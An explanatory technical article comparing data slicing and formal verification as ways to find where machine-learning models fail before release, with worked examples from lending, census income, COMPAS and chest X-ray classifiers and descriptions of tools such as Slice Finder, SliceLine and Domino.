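# Finding a machine-learning model's failures before release: data slicing and model verification

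## What slicing and verification each ask of a model

Developers have two main ways to find where a machine-learning model fails before they release it. In data slicing, they measure the model's performance on subsets of test data to find groups on which it does badly. In model verification, they specify a condition that the model's output should satisfy, then try to prove that it holds for every input in some region, or find an input that violates it. The two methods answer different questions, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

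### A model and its average error

For both slicing and verification, it is enough to treat the trained model as a mathematical function *f*. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) describes a neural network as a graph of simple operations that turns one list of numbers into another. His smallest example takes a number *x*, computes 2*x* + 1, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative, so the whole network is *f*(*x*) = max(0, 2*x* + 1). An image classifier is a larger function of the same kind. It takes a list of pixel intensities and outputs a probability for each label, and the label with the highest probability is the prediction. A language model is also a function if the random draws that pick its words are counted as part of the input.

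Developers measure *f* on test data, which are examples they kept out of training and whose right answers, called labels, they know. A loss function scores each prediction against its label. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and its average over the test data is the error rate. Some losses also account for the model's confidence. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) uses log loss, under which a perfect classifier scores 0 and a classifier that gives "yes" and "no" equal probability on every yes-or-no question scores 0.693.

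An average over all the data is a weighted average over groups. If group *g* makes up a share *w* of the data and has error rate *e*, it contributes *w* × *e* to the total, so the largest groups dominate the figure, as *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) points out. In an example from Chung and colleagues, a model uses US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its log loss over 30,000 records is 0.35, which might pass as acceptable. The loss is 0.22 for women and 0.41 for men. For the 400 people with doctorates it is 0.56, compared with 0.69 for guessing 50% every time. If the model did as well on those 400 as it does on average, the overall loss would fall by less than 0.003, too little to notice.

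The gap can be much wider than that. In *CIFA*, Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026) tested models that classify gender from photographs of faces. They grouped the images by combining attributes such as race and age with conditions such as lighting and image quality. In the worst case they found, a model was right on 92.34% of all images but only 65.91% of those in its weakest group, where random guessing between the two possible answers would get about 50%. They counted only groups above a minimum size, because accuracy on a handful of images can be very high or low by chance.

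Splitting the data by one attribute may not be enough. In December 2025 the British government published an independent test of the face-search algorithm that police run on their national database (Home Office, *Summary*, 2025). According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the false-match rate at one of the tool's lower settings was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. But the 5.5% is an average that combines a rate of 0.4% for Black men with 9.9% for Black women.

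A model can score low in a group for reasons other than having learned that group badly. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports accuracy between 0.61 and 0.92 across groups of patients in a test for an enlarged heart, and warns that part of the spread may come from how common the condition was, which ranged from 8% to 61%. For example, a model that always answered "no" would be 92% accurate in a group where 8% are ill and 39% accurate where 61% are. Averages can also hide a language model's failures in particular groups, and according to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), the public leaderboards that rank these models rarely report results by group.

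### The slicing question: how often, and for whom

The running example is an invented lender whose model takes an applicant's recorded attributes (such as income, age and type of employment) and returns a score. The lender approves applicants whose score is high enough. It has 10,000 validation records, which are past applications that were not used in training and for which it knows the right decision. The model gets 800 of them wrong, an error rate of 8%.

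A slice is a subset of the data whose members share a describable feature. One slice here is "self-employed and under 25".

| Records | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed and under 25 | 300 | 72 | 24% |
| All others | 9,700 | 728 | 7.5% |
| Total | 10,000 | 800 | 8% |

The slice holds 3% of the records and 9% of the errors. If the lender removed all 72 of those errors, the overall error rate would fall only from 8% to about 7.3%.

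Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, write the usual test for such a group as an inequality. With ℓ(*u*) for the loss on an example *u*, *S* for the slice and τ for a threshold that the developer picks, *S* counts as an error slice if

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(u) \mid u \in S] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(u)] > \tau .$$

The first term is the expected loss on the slice, and the second is the expected loss on all the data. For the lender, the difference is 24 − 8 = 16 percentage points. Chung and colleagues instead subtract the loss on the rest of the data, which gives 16.5 points. The two results are close when the slice is small. When the slice holds half the data, subtracting the overall loss gives only half the gap between the slice and the rest, because the slice raises the overall average. Comparing the slice with the rest is therefore the better guide, and a weak slice is one whose error rate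 is clearly higher than the rate on the rest of the data.

The expectations in that inequality cover more than the 10,000 records. Chung and colleagues treat the slice and its complement as samples of all possible examples, including those the model will receive after release. The 24% is therefore an estimate of the true rate among young self-employed applicants, which might be 20% or 28%. A much smaller slice would make the estimate far less certain. The lender can narrow the range by collecting more records, but some uncertainty will always remain.

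### The verification question: whether, for every input

The lender also wants something that has nothing to do with rates. If an applicant's income goes up and everything else stays the same, the score should never go down. Mathematicians call this monotonicity, and *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) defines it for credit scoring in just this form: the chosen features rise, all the others stay fixed, and the output must not fall. For the lender, write (*a*, *z*) for an applicant with income *a* and all other attributes *z*. The requirement is

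$$f(a, z) \le f(a', z) \quad \text{for all } a \le a' \text{ and all } z \text{ in the stated ranges.}$$

This is a property, or specification, which states precisely that the output satisfies a condition for every input in a region. Albarghouthi splits it into a precondition, which defines the inputs, and a postcondition, which constrains the outputs. The lender's precondition describes pairs of applicants who are identical except that one earns at least as much as the other. The postcondition compares their scores.

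Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state the general problem for a region 𝒳 and a condition ψ, together with the form in which programs usually attack it:

$$\forall x \in \mathcal{X}: \ \psi(f(x)) \qquad \text{or else} \qquad \exists x \in \mathcal{X}: \ \neg\psi(f(x)).$$

Either a model meets a condition for every input in a region, or some input breaks it. A verifier is a program that tries to determine which is true. An input that breaks the condition is called a counterexample. In a small example from Albarghouthi, the function is *x* + 1, *x* can be any number up to 0.1, and the result must be at most 1. The input 0.1 gives 1.1, so it is a counterexample and the condition does not hold.

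Monotonicity concerns two inputs at once, but for networks built from the "replace negatives with zero" step above, a program that checks ordinary bounds on inputs and outputs can decide it. Wurm (2026) proves this in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*. The program needs no modification, but someone must first translate the question into one about such bounds.

### What follows from the difference

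Slicing produces an error rate, while verification gives a yes-or-no answer about whether the model satisfies a property. The lender expects some errors, so it learns almost nothing from a single bad decision among the 10,000. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a single mistake by a learned model, which is not a bug, from a wrong output in ordinary software, which is a bug that may be worth fixing. A single failure also matters in verification, where one pair of applicants for whom more income means a lower score refutes monotonicity, however well the model does on everyone else.

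But the refutation doesn't show how common such failures are. The pair might resemble thousands of real customers or none, because a region is only a set of possible inputs. Test data do show how often different inputs occur, at least if the lender drew them from actual applicants. However, a failure rate computed from those data mainly reflects common cases, so it can miss a failure that is rare in the data but serious when it happens.

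Slicing and verification also depend on different human work. Computing an error rate requires someone to supply the right answer for each example, which costs money. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that measuring a language-model system group by group may require a query and a grade for every response, so evaluators increasingly rely on samples. Checking a property requires no labels. The lender can check that a raise never lowers a score without knowing whether anyone repaid a loan. But someone has to write the property down exactly, and for most of what a model does nobody can. As Albarghouthi observes, there is no mathematical definition of recognising a cat or of translating English into Hindi correctly, which is why people train networks for such tasks. People can still label the right answers to these tasks one case at a time,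 but properties can cover only the part of the behaviour that someone can define.

According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, a test checks only one input from the admissible set. The lender could go beyond its records by trying a hundred higher incomes for each one, which makes a million comparisons. But if the model reads ten attributes with a hundred possible values each, there are 10²⁰ possible applicants, and a million comparisons would leave nearly all of them unchecked. A proof covers them all, including combinations of values that no real applicant will have.

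It covers them only for the stated condition, however, and people read too much into such proofs. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* treats monotonic constraints as the way to ensure fairness in credit scoring. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), also about credit risk, argues instead that a monotonicity guarantee fixes the direction in which a feature moves the score but doesn't constrain error rates across groups. The second view is right if fairness means similar error rates. The lender's model could satisfy its income property and still get 72 of those 300 young self-employed applicants wrong. It could also lower somebody's score after a raise, even if it made no errors on the 10,000 records.

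### Where the two came from

Slicing grew partly out of error analysis, which involves reading a model's mistakes and guessing what they have in common. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a developer sees a toxicity filter flag a few harmless comments that mention Muslims and suspects a pattern. To find out whether the pattern is real, the developer slices a larger dataset, pulling out many more comments of that kind. Slicing also grew out of data management. Chung and colleagues present their work as an application of data-management techniques to checking models, and they describe a slice by a conjunction such as "country = Germany and gender = male", much as one would filter a database.

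Verification comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves things about programs. Albarghouthi traces it to a little-known 1949 paper, *Checking a Large Routine*, in which Alan Turing proved that a short program for computing factorials always stops with the right answer. Turing proved a small fact about each instruction, then combined these facts into a proof about the whole program. The precondition and postcondition come from a system of logic that the computer scientist Tony Hoare published in 1969. Turing could prove the whole program correct because a factorial has an exact definition, but researchers who verify neural networks have to settle for proving chosen properties.

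### Two meanings of "model verification"

"Model verification" also has a broad sense, which causes confusion. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides the life of a model into data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. The verification stage covers everything that produces evidence that the trained model meets its requirements, including running it on test data and proving formal properties. In this sense, slicing is a kind of verification. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) follows that usage when it counts error rates compared across groups as "verification evidence".

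*Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022), a survey of deployed systems, adopts the same four stages and reports that mathematical proofs of correctness are rare in practice. In banking, according to the survey, the "formal verification" step means showing that a model meets regulators' criteria, which developers do largely through extensive testing, so a model can be formally verified in the broad sense without any mathematical proof.

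From here on, "verification" means only an attempt to prove that a model has a stated property for every input in a region, or to find a counterexample. "Testing" and "evaluation" refer to measurements on test data, by slice or overall.

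## Searching recorded attributes for weak slices

In slice finding, a program searches for weak slices that nobody already suspects. It goes through combinations of recorded attributes, measures the model's error on each, and returns a short list of the worst. A lender that already suspects its model does poorly on young self-employed applicants doesn't need this search, because it can quickly filter its records and compute the error rate for that group.

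### The number of candidates

Each condition in a slice fixes one attribute, as in "employment = self-employed and age = under 25". Hardly any two applicants have exactly the same value for a numeric attribute such as income, so the developer divides numeric attributes into ranges, either of equal width or with equal numbers of records. For attributes with too many values, Chung and colleagues keep the most frequent values and group the rest as "other".

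For an attribute with five values, a slice can fix any one of the values or leave the attribute free, which makes six options. If the lender records ten such attributes, there are 6¹⁰ − 1 possible slices, or about 60 million. Twenty attributes give about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. With only 10,000 records, most of these slices are empty, but a program still needs a way to avoid checking them all. Allowing at most three conditions per slice reduces the 60 million to 16,175.

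### Slice Finder

Chung and colleagues built a program called Slice Finder, which looks for large weak slices with short descriptions. It compares each candidate slice *S* with the rest of the data, *R*, and applies two tests to the gap. One is Welch's t-test, a standard test for whether two groups have different means when their sizes and variances differ:

$$t = \frac{m_S - m_R}{\sqrt{\dfrac{v_S}{|S|} + \dfrac{v_R}{|R|}}}$$

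Here *m* is the mean loss in a group, *v* is the variance of its individual losses, and |*S*| and |*R*| are the numbers of records. The denominator estimates how much the gap would vary from sample to sample. When every loss is 0 or 1, the variance is the error rate times one minus the error rate, so the lender can work out its own case by hand:

$$t = \frac{0.240 - 0.075}{\sqrt{0.1824/300 + 0.0694/9700}} \approx 6.7$$

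If young self-employed applicants really had the same error rate as everyone else, a gap this large would arise by luck less than once in a billion samples. (A program that tests thousands of slices also has to correct for the number of tests.)

The other test is the effect size, which measures how big the gap is compared with the spread of the losses:

$$\phi = \sqrt{2} \times \frac{m_S - m_R}{\sqrt{v_S + v_R}}$$

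For the lender, the effect size is about 0.46. An effect size of 1 means that the two groups differ by one standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

The program needs both tests because *t* depends heavily on the number of records. In a million records split into halves with error rates of 8.5% and 8%, *t* is about 9 but the effect size is only 0.02, so the gap is real but hardly matters. If the lender's slice were a tenth the size, with the same error rates, its effect size would still be about 0.46, but *t* would drop to about 2.1.

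The census-income model from the previous section shows how effect size differs from plain loss. These are some of the slices that Chung and colleagues list:

| Slice | Records | Log loss | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30,000 | 0.35 | n/a |
| Men | 20,000 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Professional specialty | 4,000 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Bachelor's degree | 5,000 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Master's degree | 1,600 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
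| Doctorate | 400 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

The model has a higher loss on people in professional occupations than on men, but the effect size for professionals is lower because it depends on the loss for the rest of the data. For men, the rest of the data is women, whose loss is unusually low (0.22). For professionals, it is people in all other occupations, whose loss is about 0.34.

The results depend heavily on the effect-size threshold, which the developer has to choose. Chung and colleagues used 0.4 in their experiments, and at that level none of the slices in the table counts as weak, not even people with doctorates. Instead, the first slice the program listed was married people, who make up nearly half the data and have an effect size of 0.58. Husbands and wives followed as separate slices, along with 94 people who each had a capital gain of exactly $3,103.

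### Lattice search and decision trees

That list follows the order in which Slice Finder ranks its results, with the fewest conditions first, then the largest slices, then the largest effect sizes. The search follows the same order, starting with all slices that have a single condition and computing their effect sizes. It runs the significance test on those above the threshold and reports the ones that pass. It then adds one more condition to each slice that missed the threshold or failed the significance test, and repeats the process until it has as many results as the user asked for. Chung and colleagues call this lattice search because the slices form a lattice in which each slice sits below the broader slices that contain it.

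Suppose 1,500 of the lender's applicants are self-employed, with an error rate of 12%, and 1,200 are under 25, with an error rate of 11%. Their effect sizes are about 0.16 and 0.12, so neither slice passes a threshold of 0.4. The program combines them at the next level and finds the weak slice, self-employed applicants under 25. But if the self-employed slice had passed the threshold on its own, Slice Finder would have reported it without searching for the younger applicants within it. This keeps the list short, but it can hide the worst part of a weak slice because the reported error rate is an average over the whole slice.

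Slice Finder can also train a decision tree to predict which records the model gets wrong, and treat the branches of the tree as slices. A tree divides the data into groups that don't overlap, so if two weak slices share records, it can find at most one of them. It can also produce long descriptions of tiny groups, such as a slice of the census data that took four conditions to describe and contained seven people. Chung and colleagues compared tree search with lattice search on synthetic data, where they planted weak slices by randomly flipping the labels of about half the records in each chosen slice. Lattice search recovered the planted slices more accurately. It is the better default unless the data are so large that it can't finish. Even then, sampling may be enough, since both searches mostly agreed with their full-data results when run on 1/128 of the census data.

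### SliceLine: one score and a safe way to skip

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, objected to the rule that hides smaller slices inside larger ones, and to the lack of any guarantee that a heuristic search returns the true worst slices. They replaced the two tests with a single score:

$$sc = \alpha\left(\frac{\bar e_S}{\bar e} - 1\right) - (1-\alpha)\left(\frac{n}{|S|} - 1\right)$$

The first bracket grows with the ratio of the slice's average error to the overall average. The second is a penalty that grows as the slice gets smaller. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance, and a slice must score above zero to count. The lender's slice has three times the average error and a thirty-third of the records, so at a weight of 0.95 it scores

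$$0.95\,(3 - 1) - 0.05\,(33.3 - 1) \approx 0.28.$$

It only just qualifies, and rearranging the formula shows why. Let *q* be the slice's share of all errors and *w* its share of all records. At a weight of 0.95, the score is positive only if *q* is greater than 0.053 + 0.947*w*. So a slice with less than about 5% of all errors cannot qualify, however high its error rate. A slice of 100 applicants with 40 errors has five times the average error rate, yet it scores −1.15. At a weight of 0.99, the same slice scores 2.97, higher than the young self-employed at 1.66.

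Sagadeeva and Boehm used a weight of 0.95 in most of their experiments, but their algorithm listing gives 0.5 as the default. At 0.5, no slice can score above zero, because it would need to contain more than 100% of the errors. Anyone who uses that default will therefore get an empty list. Running the search at several weights is sensible.

The score makes an exact search possible. Adding a condition to a slice can only remove records, so the number of records and the total error can only fall or stay the same. The average error can rise or fall, so a program can't discard a slice with a low average error and assume that the narrower slices inside it have low average errors too. SliceLine instead calculates the highest score that any of those narrower slices could reach.

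If the lender ignores slices of fewer than 100 records, any slice inside a group of 2,000 applicants with 40 errors has between 100 and 2,000 records and at most 40 errors. The highest score possible within those limits is −0.91, so the program can skip every slice inside the group without missing anything. It can't skip the young self-employed. Before the program counts that slice, the only limits available are the figures for under-25s, 1,200 records and 132 errors. A slice of 132 records that were all errors would score about 7.2, so the program has to count the actual records and errors. Once it has a full list of results, it can also skip any group whose highest possible score is below the lowest score on the list.

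With these bounds, SliceLine searched the census data for slices of up to three conditions in 5.6 seconds. Chung and colleagues had reported more than 100 seconds for Slice Finder, although they used a single worker. On 192 million advertising records, SliceLine took less than 45 minutes on a cluster, partly because only 209 of about 76 million single-condition slices had enough records. The search is exact only down to the depth where it stops, and Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four conditions on several datasets with many correlated attributes.

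### Other measures of failure

An error rate combines mistakes that may have very different consequences, such as refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it and approving one for someone who won't. *Looking for Trouble*, by Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, presents DivExplorer, a tool that searches on false-positive and false-negative rates separately. It measures how far a slice's rate diverges from the rate on all the data, and it covers every slice above a minimum size.

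They ran it on COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. Of the people who did not reoffend, 8.8% had been marked as high risk (the false-positive rate). Among African-American men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offences, this rate was 30.8%. For white defendants over 45, the score more often made the opposite error, missing 92.9% of those who did reoffend, compared with 69.8% overall.

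DivExplorer also uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory, to estimate how much each condition contributes to the divergence. The method averages a condition's effect over every possible order of adding the conditions. For the slice with the 30.8% rate, prior offences contributed most, followed by race, while sex added little. A complete search also finds conditions that reduce a gap. The false-positive rate was 15.0% for African-American men but 9.7% for those with no prior offences, which is close to the overall rate. Slice Finder would not have examined that smaller group if it had already reported the larger one.

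Some common measures, such as the F1 score, aren't averages over records. F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives that it finds. In *AutoSlicer*, Liu, Rosen and Suganthan G. C. (2022) handle such measures by repeatedly resampling the data and recomputing the measure on every slice, which also gives an estimate of its uncertainty. They cite the lack of such an estimate as a weakness of SliceLine.

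AutoSlicer spreads the work over many machines and first examines the slices whose gaps are closest to significance. On census data, it found about as many slices as an exhaustive search in about an eighth of the computing time. It found over 300 slices, too many for most teams to investigate one by one.

*Model Slicing for Responsible AI* (Godfrey, Golab and colleagues, 2025) surveys a newer group of methods that slice by recourse, which is what a rejected applicant would have to change to be accepted. In its toy example of 16 loan applicants, the model is right about all seven women but only six of the nine men. However, the rejected women would need their income to rise by an average of 45.2, in the example's units, compared with 24.9 for the rejected men. A search for low accuracy would flag the men and miss the women's disadvantage.

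By 2025 researchers were mostly extending these programs rather than replacing them. The DivExplorer project had added a hierarchical search and applied its method to speech models. In *Incremental SliceLine for Iterative ML Model Debugging under Updates*, Zoepffel, Dionysio and Boehm reuse the results of an earlier search when the data or model changes slightly. Their search is up to ten times faster than a fresh one and, by default, returns exactly the same results.

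### Choices before the search

The lender has to decide whether to search on loss or error rate. A correct prediction made with 90% probability has a log loss of 0.11, while one made with 75% probability has a loss of 0.29. Loss can therefore reveal groups on which the model is less confident before it starts making mistakes. If the lender uses only the final decision, error rate is closer to what applicants experience, and DivExplorer's approach doesn't need access to the model's probabilities.

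Ranges for numeric attributes can hide a weak slice if they are too wide. Pastor and colleagues note that when a range is split, at least one part diverges from the average at least as much as the whole range did. For example, splitting "more than three prior offences" in two showed a larger gap for people with more than seven. But the parts are smaller and may fall below the minimum size. *FreaAI* (Ackerman, Raz and Zalmanovici, 2021) chooses the ranges automatically by repeatedly shrinking an interval and checking whether performance gets worse. On census data, where the model was about 85% accurate overall, it found that accuracy dropped to about 80% for people aged 33 to 64.

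The minimum slice size differs widely between tools. SliceLine's default is 32 records or 1% of the data, whichever is larger, so the lender would ignore groups of fewer than 100. A bank with a million records would ignore groups of fewer than 10,000, which is hard to defend if the errors are serious. A separate Python library, Sliceline, has a default minimum of 10 records, and Liu and colleagues set theirs at one. A fixed number makes more sense than a percentage, because the uncertainty in a slice's error rate depends on how many records the slice has and hardly at all on the size of the whole dataset.

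How many attributes to combine depends partly on how much data there is. If each attribute has five equally common values, a slice defined by two attributes contains about 400 of the lender's records, and one defined by three contains about 80. Ackerman and colleagues draw on software testing, where most faults involve only a few variables, and report that combining one to three attributes already uncovers many problems. Three is a reasonable limit for a dataset of the lender's size.

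A search can also compare a new model with the one it would replace. Chung and colleagues subtract the old model's loss from the new model's on each record and then search as usual. This catches failures that an ordinary search can't. Suppose the new model has an error rate of 7% overall and 6% on pensioners. An ordinary search wouldn't flag pensioners, even if the old model's error rate on them was 2% and the update tripled it. SliceLine can't use these differences directly, because its bounds assume that no record has a negative error. The lender could instead count only the records that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

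### Attributes that nobody recorded

None of these programs can report a slice whose defining attribute is missing from the data. If the lender's model does badly on people who recently moved from abroad and no column records that, the search can find at most a rough stand-in, such as a short credit history. Photographs and free text often come with no useful columns. Yang and colleagues looked at 20 popular text projects on a model-evaluation platform and found that developers sliced almost entirely by existing labels or by properties a simple program can compute, such as text length.

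If a dataset doesn't record an attribute, another model can partly fill the gap by labeling the data. In Yang and colleagues' system, SemSlicer, the user names an attribute, such as "mentions Muslims", and a language model answers yes or no for each text. A stronger model can label a few examples to guide the one doing the labeling. Keyword search is a poor substitute. In a set of hotel reviews, searching for the word "location" found only 6% of the reviews about location, and a hand-tuned list of related words found 65%.

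Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices whose true members they knew. The best fully automatic version averaged an F1 score of 71.6%, and some help from a person raised the best result to 75.9%. The automatic version was accurate enough to identify all seven slices on which the tested models did significantly worse, with one false alarm. Labelling 6,000 texts for one attribute cost about $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for human workers. The labelling models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

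Even with better models, users will still have to say exactly what the slice should contain. A researcher who asked for texts about gender got many that merely used gendered pronouns, and realised they wanted texts about gendered power imbalances.

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) applies slice search to images. Safety experts list attributes that matter for the system, such as a pedestrian's age or how much of the person is hidden from view. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, labels each image with these attributes, and SliceLine searches the resulting table.

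Wrong labels pull a weak slice's measured error rate toward the rate for other images. Suppose a slice has a true error rate of 24% and everything else 7.5%, but only 60% of the images CLIP puts in the slice belong there. The measured rate is then 0.6 × 24 + 0.4 × 7.5, or 17.4%. Gannamaneni and colleagues reverse this calculation to recover the true rate. To do so, they need to know how often CLIP's "yes" and "no" labels are right, which they can estimate by checking a sample by hand.

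The simple version of their correction assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to those of the model under test. Their experiments showed that this isn't always true, since a dark, blurred figure, for example, is hard for both models. A fuller formula accounts for the connection, but estimating its extra terms takes a lot of human labelling.

Godfrey and colleagues list slicing large language models as an open problem, partly because it is unclear what the attributes should be when the task is to generate text. Other models have the same problem on a smaller scale, since someone has to think of an attribute before a machine can label it. If the experts list only age, clothing and visibility, the search won't reveal that a detector fails on people pushing bicycles.

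## Finding weak slices when no attributes are recorded

In slice discovery, a program searches for weak slices in photographs, text or other data without useful attributes. Because it cannot filter by attribute, it usually uses a neural network to turn each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar examples close together. It then looks for regions where the model often fails. For example, if a detector fails on people pushing bicycles, those photographs may lie near one another even though nobody recorded which ones contained bicycles.

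The members of a useful group must also share something a person can name. A group made up of all the model's mistakes has a 100% error rate, but the developer learns nothing new from it.

### A hidden subgroup in chest X-rays

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a medical case that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported in 2019. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that shows on the X-ray. Some models for detecting collapsed lungs had learned to rely on the drain, so they often missed the condition in patients without one. Those patients may still be waiting for treatment, and a missed diagnosis could kill them.

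In an invented example, a hospital tests a model on 1,000 X-rays of collapsed lungs, 800 of which show a drain. The model detects 95% of the cases with a drain and 60% of those without, so it detects 88% overall but misses 80 of the 200 cases without a drain. The hospital could compute the two rates if it knew which images showed drains. Many chest X-ray datasets don't record that, according to Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*, a plain-language account of the Domino work.

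### How Domino works

Domino (2022) embeds the examples, groups them, and describes each group in words. It needs labelled test data and the model's predictions, but no access to the model's inner workings. Researchers still compare new methods with it.

Domino embeds images and text in the same space. It uses one network for images and another for text, trained on pairs of pictures and captions so that the distance between an image and a phrase reflects how well they match. For ordinary photographs, Domino uses CLIP. For X-rays and EEG recordings of brain activity, it uses similar networks trained on medical data paired with text.

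Domino then sorts the examples with a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several groups. Each group has a centre and a spread in the embedding space, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions. The program looks for the groups that make the observed data most probable, by maximising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j} P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}.$$

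Here *z* is an example's embedding, *y* its true label and *ŷ* the model's prediction. *S*<sub>j</sub> is group *j*, and P(*S*<sub>j</sub>) is that group's share of the data. The developer chooses γ, which sets the weight of labels and predictions relative to the embedding.

Suppose the model fails to recognise a car in a photo that could belong to either of two equally large groups. In both groups, 90% of the photos show cars, but the model predicts "car" for 90% of group A and only 20% of group B. If the photo's embedding fits both groups equally well and γ is 1, the weights are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for A and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for B, so the photo belongs to B with a probability of 89%. If the embedding fits A a hundred times better, the photo belongs to A with a probability of 93%. But with the same embedding and a γ of 10, B would be about ten million times more likely than A. A high γ produces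 groups with consistent errors whose members may have little in common, while a low γ produces groups that look alike but mix successes with failures.

To describe a group, Domino averages the embeddings of the group's members and subtracts the average embedding of their most common class. It then compares the result with thousands of candidate phrases and returns the closest match. Without the subtraction, the closest phrase for a group of racing cars might be "car".

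In an example from Stanford AI Lab, Domino was used to examine how well a standard image classifier recognised cars. Two of the groups Domino found suggested that the classifier did poorly on photos taken inside cars and photos of racing cars. A company building self-driving cars might not mind the failures on interiors, but a broadcaster of motor races would care about the failures on racing cars.

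### What the benchmark planted

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's weak slices, so it is hard to tell how many a method misses. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore built 1,235 test cases with weak slices they had planted. They started from datasets with detailed labels, including 377,110 chest X-rays and over 200,000 celebrity faces with 40 attributes each, and did not give the methods under test the labels that defined the slices.

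The researchers planted the weaknesses in three ways. They made slices rare by cutting a subclass to 1% to 10% of its class, and created noisy labels by mislabeling 1% to 30% of a subclass. They created misleading shortcuts by introducing a correlation of 0.2 to 0.8 between the right answer and another attribute, such as sky in photos of birds. They then trained a model on the altered data and kept the case only if the model's accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower on the planted slice than elsewhere. They also simulated some models' predictions, scattering the errors outside the planted slice at random so that other weak slices were unlikely.

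The main measure is precision at 10. For each group it finds, the program lists the ten examples that fit best, and the score is the share of those ten that belong to the planted slice. The benchmark uses the group that best matches the planted slice, but a developer who doesn't know the planted slice couldn't identify that group. Examples after the tenth also don't count, so a method can score 1.0 while missing most of the slice.

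Domino recovered 36% of the planted slices, while no earlier method recovered more than 23%. On ordinary photographs, its top phrase was the correct name for the planted slice in 35% of the cases with rare slices, 41% of those with shortcuts and 39% of those with noisy labels. The correct name was among the top ten phrases in about half the cases or slightly more.

Domino missed nearly two-thirds of the slices in a test its own developers designed. Real weak slices may be even harder to find, because each planted slice had a single nameable attribute and most had a clear drop in accuracy. The test may also understate Domino's performance, because a trained model may have weaknesses that nobody planted, and the test doesn't count those that Domino finds. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools can give people a false sense of security, and recommend running standard evaluations as well.

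### What the embedding leaves out

A program can group examples only by differences that the embedding represents. If two X-rays differ only in a faint detail that the network doesn't encode, their embeddings are nearly identical, and the program can't separate a weak slice defined by that detail from other examples.

The choice of embedding had a large effect in the Domino experiments. With simulated predictions on photographs, CLIP gave a precision at 10 of 0.57, which was 9 points higher than a strong network trained on images alone and 23 points higher than a network with random weights. On EEG recordings, a network also trained on written reports scored 0.70, compared with 0.53 for a network trained without them.

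Many earlier methods used the tested model's activations as the embedding. This was nearly 15 points worse than using CLIP on photographs. A model that fails on a rare subclass may never have learned what distinguishes it, in which case its activations can't separate that subclass from the others. The gap was much smaller for planted shortcuts, because a model that relies on sky to recognise birds has to represent sky.

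Grouping also matters less when the error comes from a shortcut. On ordinary photographs with planted shortcuts, Domino's mixture model did worse than simply separating false positives, false negatives, true positives and true negatives. This makes sense because, if a model treats sky as evidence of a bird, its false positives are already mostly pictures of sky. On rare slices and noisy labels, the mixture model had a precision of 0.64, about twice that of the next-best method. A developer can reasonably look through the false positives and false negatives before running a more elaborate method.

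### Medical images with reports and metadata

An X-ray usually comes with a radiologist's report and technical data about how the image was taken. In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) extended Domino to use both. They turned the technical data into short sentences, embedded the images, reports and sentences with a medical version of CLIP, and joined the resulting vectors before grouping the X-rays.

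One of their experiments reversed the chest-drain case by selecting training images so that tubes and other support devices appeared mostly in patients without a collapsed lung, with a correlation of 0.7. They repeated the experiment 100 times, each time with 1,000 training images and 300 test images, 60 of which came from the group on which the model did badly. In the other experiments, they made side-view images of enlarged hearts rare and gave wrong labels to 30% of the front-view images that showed a medical finding.

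| Input to the grouping step | Support devices | Rare side views | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Image and technical data | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Report and technical data | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Technical data only | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| No grouping | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

The figures are precision at 10, except in the last row, which is the share of all misclassified images that had the planted attribute. For support devices, grouping by image alone raised the figure from 0.47 to 0.57, or one more relevant image in every ten. Adding technical data raised it to 0.64. For wrong labels, only three of the seven input combinations that Liu and colleagues tried did better than no grouping.

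An ordinary search of recorded attributes could have found the slice of rare side views without any embeddings, because the technical data include the direction of the view. The result for support devices is therefore a better guide than the 0.91 for side views to how the method would do on an attribute that nobody recorded. The gain for support devices is modest.

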